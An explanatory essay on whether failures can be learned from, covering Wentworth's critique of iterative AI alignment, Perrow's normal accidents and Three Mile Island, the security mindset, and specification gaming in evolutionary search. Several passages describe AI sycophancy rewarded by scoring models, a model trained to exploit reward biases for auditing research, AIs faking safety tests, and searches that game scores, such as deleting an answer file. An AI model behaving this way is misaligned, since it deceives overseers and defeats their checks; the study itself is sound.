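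Training on approval can therefore spread a fault or remove it, depending on which answers people reward. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong guess by the user to each. They then scored answers with publicly available programs of the kind that replace human raters during training. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than correct ones. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from more candidates, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Because every question contained a wrong guess, the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

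This supports the mechanism Wentworth described, but not his verdict on the whole method, since the same pressure corrected the fault on most of the questions. It is also a reason to be wary of adding more feedback. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if each round of human input pushes a model towards agreement, further rounds may make the problem worse.

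### Not knowing what to ask

In Wentworth's next example, a man asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works, he shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean power. The model would have told him that someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, but he never thought to ask. Once others work this out, anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

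Observation fails here because the generator runs perfectly in every test, and nobody testing it would discover the bomb by accident. Trying again also fails because people cannot take back information once they have shared it, a point Wentworth stressed in an earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Restricting an AI to reversible actions would therefore rule out sharing information, without which it could do very little.

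The right question doesn't help much if nobody can check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks to him like a ceremony. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord can't diagnose the problem, and so can't learn from his mistakes, because he knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, even if he hears them argue. He could make the powder himself, but he would be mixing explosives by following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

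The lord could light a pinch of the powder from a safe distance, so his position is slightly better than it sounds. That kind of test fails when a danger does not show up in a small sample. Asking an expert may not help either, since people who know little about a field often can't tell its good experts from its bad ones.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Wentworth takes his last example from another AI researcher, Paul Christiano. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try different arguments on him and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less use if I want to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because I can't tell from the results whether I have succeeded. Bob might be satisfied with his decision, but he would also be satisfied if I had manipulated him skilfully. The police have a similar problem with reported crimes, which fall when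 there is less crime but also when victims stop coming forward.

People can't reliably correct mistakes when they can't tell whether a change made things better. They then tend to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and Christiano expects such proxies to diverge from the real goals over time. Wentworth considers this the main reason trial and error is unlikely to be enough for AI. He argues that people in other fields usually know what they want, but in alignment, finding that out is a central part of the problem.

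People can sometimes learn from mistakes even when their goal is vague, because to avoid the worst failures they only need to agree on what those failures are. Doctors can't reduce health to a single number, but they agree that a treatment is bad if it kills most patients.

### Faults within reach and out of reach

Wentworth argues that if iterative design can align AI, people will probably survive anyway, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Critics object that there is a range between working and failing, and that it may include cases where people survive only because someone improved the iterative process.

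A simple model shows what is right on each side. Suppose that a share *h* of a product's faults never shows, and that each round of correction removes a share *q* of the visible faults that remain. After *n* rounds, the share of the original faults still present is

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If no faults are hidden, five rounds leave 3% of the faults when each round removes half of them, but 59% when each round removes only a tenth. As the critics say, a better method helps a lot in this case. But if a fifth of the faults are hidden, even the better method leaves 22.5% after five rounds and 20% after fifty, because more rounds of the same kind don't remove the hidden faults. Wentworth has replied to the critics that people are unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin, so a little extra iteration would rarely decide the outcome. He has no measurements to support this guess about AI.

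People can also reduce *h* by turning a hidden problem into one they can test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained a model to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers. Testers who can only talk to this model have trouble exposing the flaw. But the researchers who planted it know what it is, so they can use the model to find out which auditing methods work.

A method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3% at spotting a flaw that other researchers had planted, where guessing scores 50%, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The problems with that experiment make this result hard to interpret, because a model that was never given the story may contain no information that its answer is wrong, which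 would leave the detector nothing to find. Still, auditors should test a method on more than one kind of fault before they rely on it.

### Would a broader question have caught the bomb?

The man with the fusion generator could have asked the AI whether there was any reason not to publish the plans, which wouldn't have required him to think of bombs. Training could also help inventors, for instance by teaching them to have a colleague look for ways to misuse each design. Either would probably have worked in this case, because turning an energy source into a weapon is a familiar idea. Both are less likely to help with a danger that nobody has a name for. And if the inventor asks the general question but can't check the AI's answer, he is in the same position as the lord.

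In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth wanted an AI's designers, not its users, to deal with such dangers, and compared this to a table saw that stops when it touches skin. If 10,000 people use an AI and each has a 99.9% chance of asking the right question, the chance that all of them ask it is less than one in 20,000. A designer who builds in the check has to get it right only once. One reader replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools, and could keep falling. This is a fair reply for tools whose accidents leave most people unharmed and able to learn.

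Another reader thought the story was about misuse. In that case, as with Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, foresight would help only if someone could also stop the design from spreading.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that people must align a dangerously powerful AI on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a failure would leave them no chance to recover. They can still learn from experiments before then. A bomb disposal officer can practise on dummies for years before she handles a live bomb. AI researchers can likewise make weaker models fail on purpose and compare ways of correcting them.

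How much people can learn from mistakes with safe systems depends on how closely those systems resemble the dangerous ones. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he titled the essay in which he wrote this *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He apparently doesn't think that good behaviour in today's models is enough to show that stronger ones will behave well.

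Experiments also put less pressure on people than accidents do. After a bridge collapses, engineers have to explain why before anyone will trust the next one, whereas a company can ignore a worrying laboratory result and release the product. People may also not recognise the critical try when it comes. If AI improves in small steps, they may learn only afterwards which step was irreversible.

### Is failure certain?

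Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that trying to reach a safe superhuman AI by iteration would be reckless and would probably fail, though he does not share Wentworth's certainty. Harms studies how to make AI corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it and shut it down. He imagines starting with an AI about as capable as a team of a thousand very clever people. It behaves corrigibly in situations like those in its training, while specialists read its reasoning, set traps for it and control how many copies run. He goes through Wentworth's reasons for expecting failure and finds them all serious, but none obviously fatal.

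In a rough estimate that he calls thinking out loud, Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people should be aiming for. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. This calculation treats the dangers as independent and assumes that there are no others. A fourth danger with a 50% chance of causing disaster would halve the result.

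Much of the disagreement is about what people can learn from behaviour. Harms compares the AI to an algebra student. A teacher who sees correct answers can't be certain that the student understands, because he may be cheating or picking up hints from her face. But she can set harder problems, check for hidden devices and leave the room, and each test he passes is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth replies that training acts only on what the AI outputs, so it can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, which may be easier than actually searching. He adds that people who measure one thing to learn about another usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

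The value of a test depends on how often a faker would pass it. Suppose the teacher thinks the student is equally likely to understand or to be faking, and a student who understands passes 95% of the time. If a faker passes only 20% of the time, one pass raises the chance that the student understands from 50% to about 83%. If a faker also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the student takes. Wentworth's advice to ignore such evidence is too sweeping, since people can look for tests that a faker would fail. Those tests are harder to find when the AI can tell it is being tested, and Harms expects the approach to break down for a vastly superhuman AI.

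### A test for learning by error

Before relying on trial and error, the makers of a technology can check whether each step of the loop would work:

1. **Survival.** Take the worst failure for which anyone has described a specific mechanism. Could the people affected recover, and would they still have the means to repair the damage?
2. **Visibility.** Plant a known fault in a trial version. Do the people who will monitor the real one notice it, and do they lose anything by reporting it?
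3. **Speed.** Estimate how long a harm would take to appear. How many people will the product have reached by then?
4. **Diagnosis.** Show the people in charge some past failures, each with the true explanation and a plausible false one. Do they choose correctly more often than chance?
5. **Success.** Ask the people affected to write down in advance which results they would count as failures. Could the product meet all its targets and still produce one of them?
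6. **Withdrawal.** Rehearse a recall. How much of what is in use could the makers actually change or take back?

The most important question is whether the worst failure is survivable. If that failure would be small and stay small, the makers can learn slowly, even with poor answers to the other questions. If a single failure could be ruinous, good answers to the other questions won't make up for it, and the makers need a smaller or better contained version in which the same fault would be survivable. The inventor of the garage generator can't withdraw his plans once they are public, but he can lock up a single prototype. He should learn from that prototype and ask a weapons expert to review the design before he shares it.

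## Can failures in complex systems be foreseen at all?

Asking an expert to review a design helps only if the expert could find the danger by thinking about it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems nobody can. He thought small failures in these systems would sooner or later combine in a way that no designer anticipated and no training manual covered. He called such an event a normal accident, or system accident. "Normal" here means that the system itself makes the accident unavoidable, though it may be very rare. Perrow did not count as normal the far more common accidents in which a single part breaks and does harm that somebody could have prevented.

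### Complexity and coupling

A system is interactively complex, in Perrow's terms, if its parts can affect one another in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one can upset the other. Parts that sit close together or share a supply also add to this complexity, as do indirect readings from which operators must infer what is happening. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle and one near the end do not interact in hidden ways.

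A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack. Its steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and only one method works. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his own theory, combined the two properties in a grid:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
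| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When a dam cracks, engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. When something baffling goes wrong at a university, staff have months to sort it out. Operators in a nuclear plant may not understand a failure or have time to stop it. Perrow wanted people to simplify such systems, build more slack into them, shrink them or, if the possible catastrophe was bad enough, give them up. Some systems have already become safer in these ways. Jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and air traffic controllers gained some slack once they could keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes.

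Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole system. Complexity calls for letting operators on the spot decide, because they can best make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

Adding safety devices doesn't always make a system safer, because each is another part that can fail or mislead someone. Suppose a plant has two alarms, each of which fails to sound in 1% of emergencies. If they fail independently, both are silent once in 10,000 emergencies. If they share a power supply that is down 0.1% of the time, both are silent about once in 900. A third alarm on the same supply reduces this only to about once in 1,000. If its wiring adds a 0.02% chance of a short circuit that silences all three,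 the plant was safer with two alarms. Perrow gives Chernobyl as a real example, since tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown there.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper on it for the official inquiry and then an article, *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. So far everything had worked as designed. But reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% as much as before, and melts unless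 water covers it.

The relief valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, but two closed valves blocked their water. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have revealed this, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find the closed valves. The delay made little difference to the reactor, but it distracted them from the open relief valve.

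The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. Operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. As water escaped through the stuck valve and the pressure fell, the water left in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed the pressuriser's level rising, even though the reactor was losing water. Two large pumps had automatically begun to pour in about 1,000 gallons a minute, which would have kept the fuel covered. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

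The operators had other clues. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it was usually hot anyway because a valve leaked. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. More than half of the reactor's core melted.

Perrow counts four failures in this accident. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. The President's Commission that investigated the accident put more weight on people. It blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that poorly trained staff had turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident.

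### Why lists of failures run out

An engineer might try to list the dangerous combinations in advance. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. If she spent one minute on each, she could check the pairs in two working weeks and the groups of three in about 16 months. The 3.9 million groups of four would take her 33 years. A nuclear plant has many thousands of parts, and most of them can fail in more than one way.

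Some combination of failures can be likely enough to matter even when each particular combination is unlikely enough to ignore. If a system has 100 parts, and each is out of order one-thousandth of the time, independently of the others, then any given pair is out of order together only one-millionth of the time. But there are 4,950 pairs, so at least one pair is out of order together about 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year.

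If the engineer can divide the 100 parts into ten groups of ten that do not affect one another, the engineer has only 450 pairs and 1,200 sets of three left to check. This reduction is a large part of the case for simplifying systems and loosening the connections between their parts.

Engineers can also work backwards with a fault tree, starting with an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and asking which combinations of faults could produce it. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) explain in *Variability* that engineers introduced fault trees to make sure that the Minuteman missile would reach its target. Faults that are harmless alone can combine to ruin a flight, and nobody can repair a missile in flight. Working backwards saves engineers from checking harmless combinations, but they still have to know how the parts can affect one another. The designers of Three Mile Island could not have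 put misleading readings caused by steam in the reactor into a fault tree, because, according to Perrow, they had not conceived of that possibility.

### Highly optimised tolerance

Even when people foresee the likely failures correctly, preparing for them can make a system more vulnerable to the rest. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, showed this in 1999 with a model forest. It is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring squares. The yield is what remains on average:

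*yield = share of squares planted − average share burnt*

If the trees stand at random, planting more raises the yield only until they cover about 59% of the squares. Beyond that point, most trees belong to one connected mass that a single spark can destroy. A designer can do better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle made sparks much more common in some places than in others and had a program add trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most. The resulting forests had yields above 90%.

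The program put most of the barriers where sparks were common, so fires there were small. It left large unbroken stands of trees where sparks were rare. Fire sizes followed a power law, a distribution with the kind of fat tail that Taleb and colleagues describe.

A simpler forest shows the trade-off. A ranger looks after 100 hectares and expects 90% of sparks to land in the western half. She can afford enough firebreaks for eight plots, and a fire burns the whole plot it starts in. If she makes *n* equal plots in the west and 8 − *n* in the east, the average fire burns

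*0.9 × 50/n + 0.1 × 50/(8 − n)* hectares.

This is lowest with six plots in the west and two in the east. The table compares her forest with one that has four plots in each half.

| Where the sparks land | Hectares burnt, six west and two east | Hectares burnt, four in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% west, as expected | 10 | 12.5 |
| Evenly | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 90% east | 23.3 | 12.5 |

Carlson and Doyle's forests had the same weakness when sparks landed where the design did not allow for them. They were also sensitive to small flaws, because one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle see a similar pattern in computer networks, which can survive the loss of a line or a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

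They stress that the model does not represent any real system. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that their general version produces a power law of losses only because they assume other power laws. This is a problem for using the model to explain real disaster statistics, but the ranger's table shows the same fragility without any power law. The model is not an argument against planning, because fires in the designed forests are much smaller on average than in random forests of the same density. A designer can also protect against surprises by accepting a lower yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* extends the model to designers who especially dislike large losses, and finds that their forests have far fewer disastrous fires.

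### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. On an aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Researchers who studied carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants from the 1980s onwards called them high-reliability organisations. They found that the carriers had a strict hierarchy, but that even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw danger. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could combine central command with local judgement.

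The political scientist Paul Schulman (2021) describes how such organisations deal with what they don't know. Their staff choose a few events that must never happen, such as a collision or a release of radiation, and trace the conditions that could lead to them. These include high pressures and lost backup equipment, but also noisy control rooms and a loss of trust between departments. Staff stop work when they find themselves in these conditions or in ones that nobody has studied. Nuclear operators have shut down reactors when they noticed that they no longer understood the situation, without having to predict what would go wrong.

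Schulman also argues that the worst accidents, from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, came from things that people knew or should have known, not from surprises. The evidence for this at Three Mile Island is good. The fault that probably stopped the pumps had occurred there at least twice before. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had stuck open and the operators had cut the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had asked for new instructions to operators, but none had reached Three Mile Island.

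Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. They returned after the leak and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow adds that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, and nobody checks how many plants had the same conditions and no accident. Someone usually knew about the fault that led to a disaster, but the same plant may have had hundreds of other known faults that did no harm.

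High-reliability methods also depend on circumstances that a new technology may lack. Schulman notes that high-reliability organisations understand their systems well, from physics and long experience, and that public dread of accidents secures them money and political support for caution. The methods also require a safe way to stop. A pilot can refuse to take off, but an operator who shuts down a reactor still has to cool it.

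### A bear at the fence

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One near miss he describes happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them before they left the ground.

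The nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so high-reliability theory should have applied to them. According to Perrow, Sagan found that normal accident theory better explained their accidents and near misses. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents because groups within the forces put their own interests first. Sagan later argued that backup systems can do more harm than good, as the alarm at Volk Field did. Still, none of these incidents started a war. Defenders of high-reliability theory can cite the officer on the runway as support for their view, while followers of Perrow can attribute the outcome to luck.

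### Could anything disprove Perrow?

A common complaint about normal accident theory is that it can explain any outcome. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a future accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and cover only a very small category of accidents. Perrow himself excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) questions whether even Perrow's main example fits the theory.

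A claim about how often accidents happen is easier to test than a claim that they are inevitable. If a type of plant runs for 1,000 plant-years without an accident, its true accident rate is probably below one in 330 a year, since a plant type with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record. Researchers can also check whether more complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents. Perrow cites one study of chemical plants that measured both properties and supported his theory. But he also wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month. In 2017, no passenger anywhere died in the crash of a commercial jet.

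Perrow's comparison between types of system is more useful than his claim that accidents are inevitable, because people deciding whether to build a plant need to know whether to expect an accident in 50 years or in 50,000.

### Constraints instead of sequences

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that designers can prevent accidents without predicting each sequence of failures. She attributes accidents to designs that lack or fail to enforce a constraint on the behaviour of the whole system. *System safety* (2018) explains that her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers organisations as well as machines. It also quotes her warning that improving one part can make the whole system worse.

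For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open. An engineer can enforce this constraint with a switch that cuts the motor, without listing every broken sensor, software fault or impatient passenger that might cause the lift to move. At Three Mile Island, the constraints could have been that water must always cover the fuel and that operators must be able to see whether it does. A water-level gauge in the reactor would have helped them whatever the cause of the leak.

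Anticipating bad outcomes is a much smaller task than anticipating every way to reach them, because there are far fewer outcomes. But somebody still has to think of the outcomes, and the constraints meant to prevent them can conflict. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a constraint when they kept the pressuriser from filling up. That rule was sensible in normal operation, but during the accident it led them to uncover the fuel.

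### Safety-I and Safety-II

Researchers in resilience engineering doubt that any design can be complete. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes "Safety-I", the usual aim that as few things as possible go wrong, from "Safety-II", the aim that as many things as possible go right. It argues that a procedure that fails once in 10,000 times succeeds the other 9,999 because people adjust their work to conditions that the rules did not cover. It therefore recommends that safety managers study these adjustments, since a rule that forbids them may remove what keeps patients safe. This is close to Wildavsky's idea of resilience, applied to daily hospital work.

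Hollnagel and colleagues class Leveson's model with Safety-I because it still traces accidents back to causes. Leveson thinks that engineers who rely on staff to improvise have not finished their job. They disagree about how much anyone can predict about a system from its design. Leveson believes that engineers can usually predict how the parts will behave together, because people designed the system and know how they did it. Hollnagel and colleagues think that nobody can understand a system such as an intensive care unit by studying its parts separately.

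Ale and colleagues worry that trust in improvisation gives engineers an excuse to stop looking for faults, which also saves money. They point out that someone may die before the staff have adapted. Whether a response succeeds also depends on whose outcomes are counted. The airport at Faro in Portugal was resilient in that it reopened within 24 hours of an airliner crash in 1992, but the crash killed more than 50 people.

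Human judgement both harmed and helped at Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse by cutting the flow of cooling water, but Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours later. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, which is sensible as long as designers do not rely on someone arriving with the right insight.

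### Knowing that something will fail

Complexity is a reason both to expect surprises and to doubt anyone's list of them. A company cannot show that its plant is safe by saying that its engineers have dealt with every failure they could think of. A critic who describes one disaster in detail has not shown that it is likely, because it is one of an enormous number of possible combinations of failures. In the earlier example of 100 parts, it would be right to forecast that some pair will be out of order together on about two days a year, but a forecast that two particular parts will be out of order together tomorrow would almost certainly be wrong.

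People can act on the second kind of forecast by limiting how much damage a failure can do. The containment building around the reactor at Three Mile Island had to withstand the steam from a large broken pipe. Its designers did not foresee the actual accident, in which the overheated fuel produced hydrogen that exploded inside the building. The explosion raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held because it could withstand 60.

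Perrow suggests further measures that do not require anyone to know what will fail. Owners can keep spent fuel away from the reactor, build smaller plants and put them far from cities, and governments can make owners pay for accidents. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal. None was, because other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning, were missing each time. Perrow's measures would make avoiding catastrophe depend less on luck. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026), a paper on regulating quantum technologies, similarly treats anticipation as building institutions' capabilities rather than predicting outcomes precisely.

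Limiting damage still takes some foresight, because every barrier works only against certain kinds of harm. The designers of the containment building knew that the harm would come from radioactive material and that pressure could force it out, even though they did not know what would go wrong. The makers of something that copies itself or spreads through a network have a harder task, because they need to work out what would stop it before they have seen how it fails.

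## Why do attackers and optimising programs find failures that designers missed?

The faults that caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island came together by chance, which rarely produces any particular combination. Burglars and hackers look for rare faults on purpose, and some computer programs also end up searching for them, although nobody intended this. Searching can expose within hours a fault that would almost never appear in ordinary use.

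### Stumbling on a flaw and searching for it

Suppose one input in a billion makes a program fail. If customers use the program a million times and choose their inputs independently of the flaw, the chance that any of them triggers it is about 0.1%, so the company could truthfully report a million uses without a failure.

Someone searching for the flaw has two advantages. One is speed, since a computer that tries a million inputs a second gets through a billion in under 17 minutes. The other is feedback. A bicycle lock with nine dials has a billion combinations, and a thief who gets no hints needs half a billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 90.

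Password checks can leak hints in the same way. If a program compares a guess with the true password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to refuse a guess that starts with the right letter. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, but an attacker who can time the refusals needs at most 208 different guesses, though he may have to repeat each one many times to get a clear reading.

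Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A program that accepts one kilobyte of text has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it fail, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky argues that the search creates the danger, whether or not there is an enemy, because anything that selects strongly for an outcome can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

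A long record of safe use is therefore good evidence only about similar use. It doesn't show what will happen once an attacker or an optimising program starts to select for failures.

### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier described it in his blog essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card for requesting ants by post. The friend was surprised that ants could be posted, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

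He thought this habit was harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he praised a University of Washington course that tried to teach it. One student there had picked up her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then asked who else could have driven it away.

Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers already think about failure, for example by choosing a weaker bolt so that it breaks before an expensive casting does. Another reader answered that engineers mostly consider floods, lightning and heavy loads, which aren't aimed at the weakest point, whereas security experts consider failures that someone causes on purpose. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be far more common than attacks. That is better advice for a footbridge than for a cash machine, where anyone who finds a way to make it fail can profit.

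### Removing assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is noticing what a system's safety depends on and making it depend on less.

His example is a file that holds every user's password. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone might read the file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. She could then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and continue until she had seven. But an attacker who has found a way to read two hidden places can probably read the rest, just as a single power cut can silence several alarms. The extra code may also contain the bug that lets him in.

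A better solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though Yudkowsky would still protect it in case the hash turns out to have a weakness. Hashing also does little for a user whose password is "password", since an attacker can hash common words and look for a match.

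He recommends the same approach for AI. If a system might improve itself dangerously fast, its designers should make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves more. Then they don't have to guess how fast it will improve or rely on an operator to press a button in time. This resembles Leveson's constraints, because it blocks an outcome without a list of the ways to reach it. It still assumes that improvement can be measured reliably.

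The dialogue contains no data and makes some very strong claims, such as that people without the security mindset always fail to secure a complex system. The password example is convincing without those claims.

### Should a warning come with a demonstration?

Security experts often worry about flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Yudkowsky repeats the story of companies that sent customers emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. They assumed replies would go nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and received everything sent to it, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

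A busy manager could reasonably have asked for proof of harm before changing the address. A large system has millions of conceivable faults, too many for a company to act on, and asking for a demonstration is a good way to identify the real ones.

But sometimes fixing a problem costs less than demonstrating it. A company can register a domain for a few dollars a year, which is less than it would pay someone to study what happens to its stray email. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. They don't wait for an attacker to steal data with it, because a crash already shows that the code can do something they thought it could not. Critics also shouldn't be expected to demonstrate a failure when doing so would cause the disaster itself, but they can at least describe the mechanism and often show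 it on a small scale.

### Programs that breed for a score

Black-box optimisation is an automated search for whatever scores highest on a measure, without an understanding of how the result works. In one kind, called an evolutionary algorithm, the computer generates random candidates, such as programs or robot designs, and scores each one. It copies the best with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The score provides feedback, as the clicks of a lock do for someone picking it.

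Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from researchers whose searches had surprised them. These are some of the results:

| What the researchers rewarded | What the search produced | Why it scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over the ground, for simulated creatures | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Falling is fast, and each trial lasted only ten seconds |
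| Height of the creature's lowest block, to encourage jumping | A top-heavy pole that somersaulted | The block that began at the bottom swung up into the air |
| A sorting program whose output is in order | A program that returned an empty list | An empty list has nothing out of order |
| Output that matches a file of correct answers | A program that deleted the file | The test gave full marks when the file was missing |
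| Gentle braking of a landing aircraft | Enormous braking forces | The number was too big for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero |
| Wins at five-in-a-row on an endless board | Opening moves absurdly far away | Opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |

Some of these results exploit a badly chosen measure and others exploit a bug. In each case, the score was the only information the search had about what the researchers wanted. The loophole was also often easier to reach than the intended solution. Far more shapes can fall over than can walk, so a search that starts from random shapes is likely to find one that falls before it finds one that walks.

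A search also found a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert that its developers did not know about, despite decades of play. After the computer player finished the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on, and the player kept collecting points. This raised the best score by a computer program from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

The researchers could usually fix such problems, but it sometimes took several attempts. Charles Ofria studied simulated organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. He found that his test always used the same inputs, and that the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. He switched to random inputs,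 but then some organisms survived because they performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which gave them a good chance of looking slow during the test. He finally succeeded by tracking each family of organisms in its normal environment and removing any that copied faster than its ancestors.

The test removed the organisms that were fast while the researcher was measuring them and left the ones that were fast only at other times, though no organism had planned to deceive him. The same could happen to anyone who repeatedly discards whatever fails a safety test.

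### Are these only the memorable cases?

People tell more stories about searches that go wrong than about searches that work as intended. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, because the number of ordinary runs is unknown.

Many of the surprises were also good ones. Researchers searched for the fastest gait in which a six-legged robot's feet never touch the ground. They expected to find none, but the search found one in which the robot lies on its back and walks on its elbows. In another experiment, wheeled robots reached a light by spinning towards it instead of steering. Spinning looked clumsy, but it worked better than the textbook method at high speed, and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

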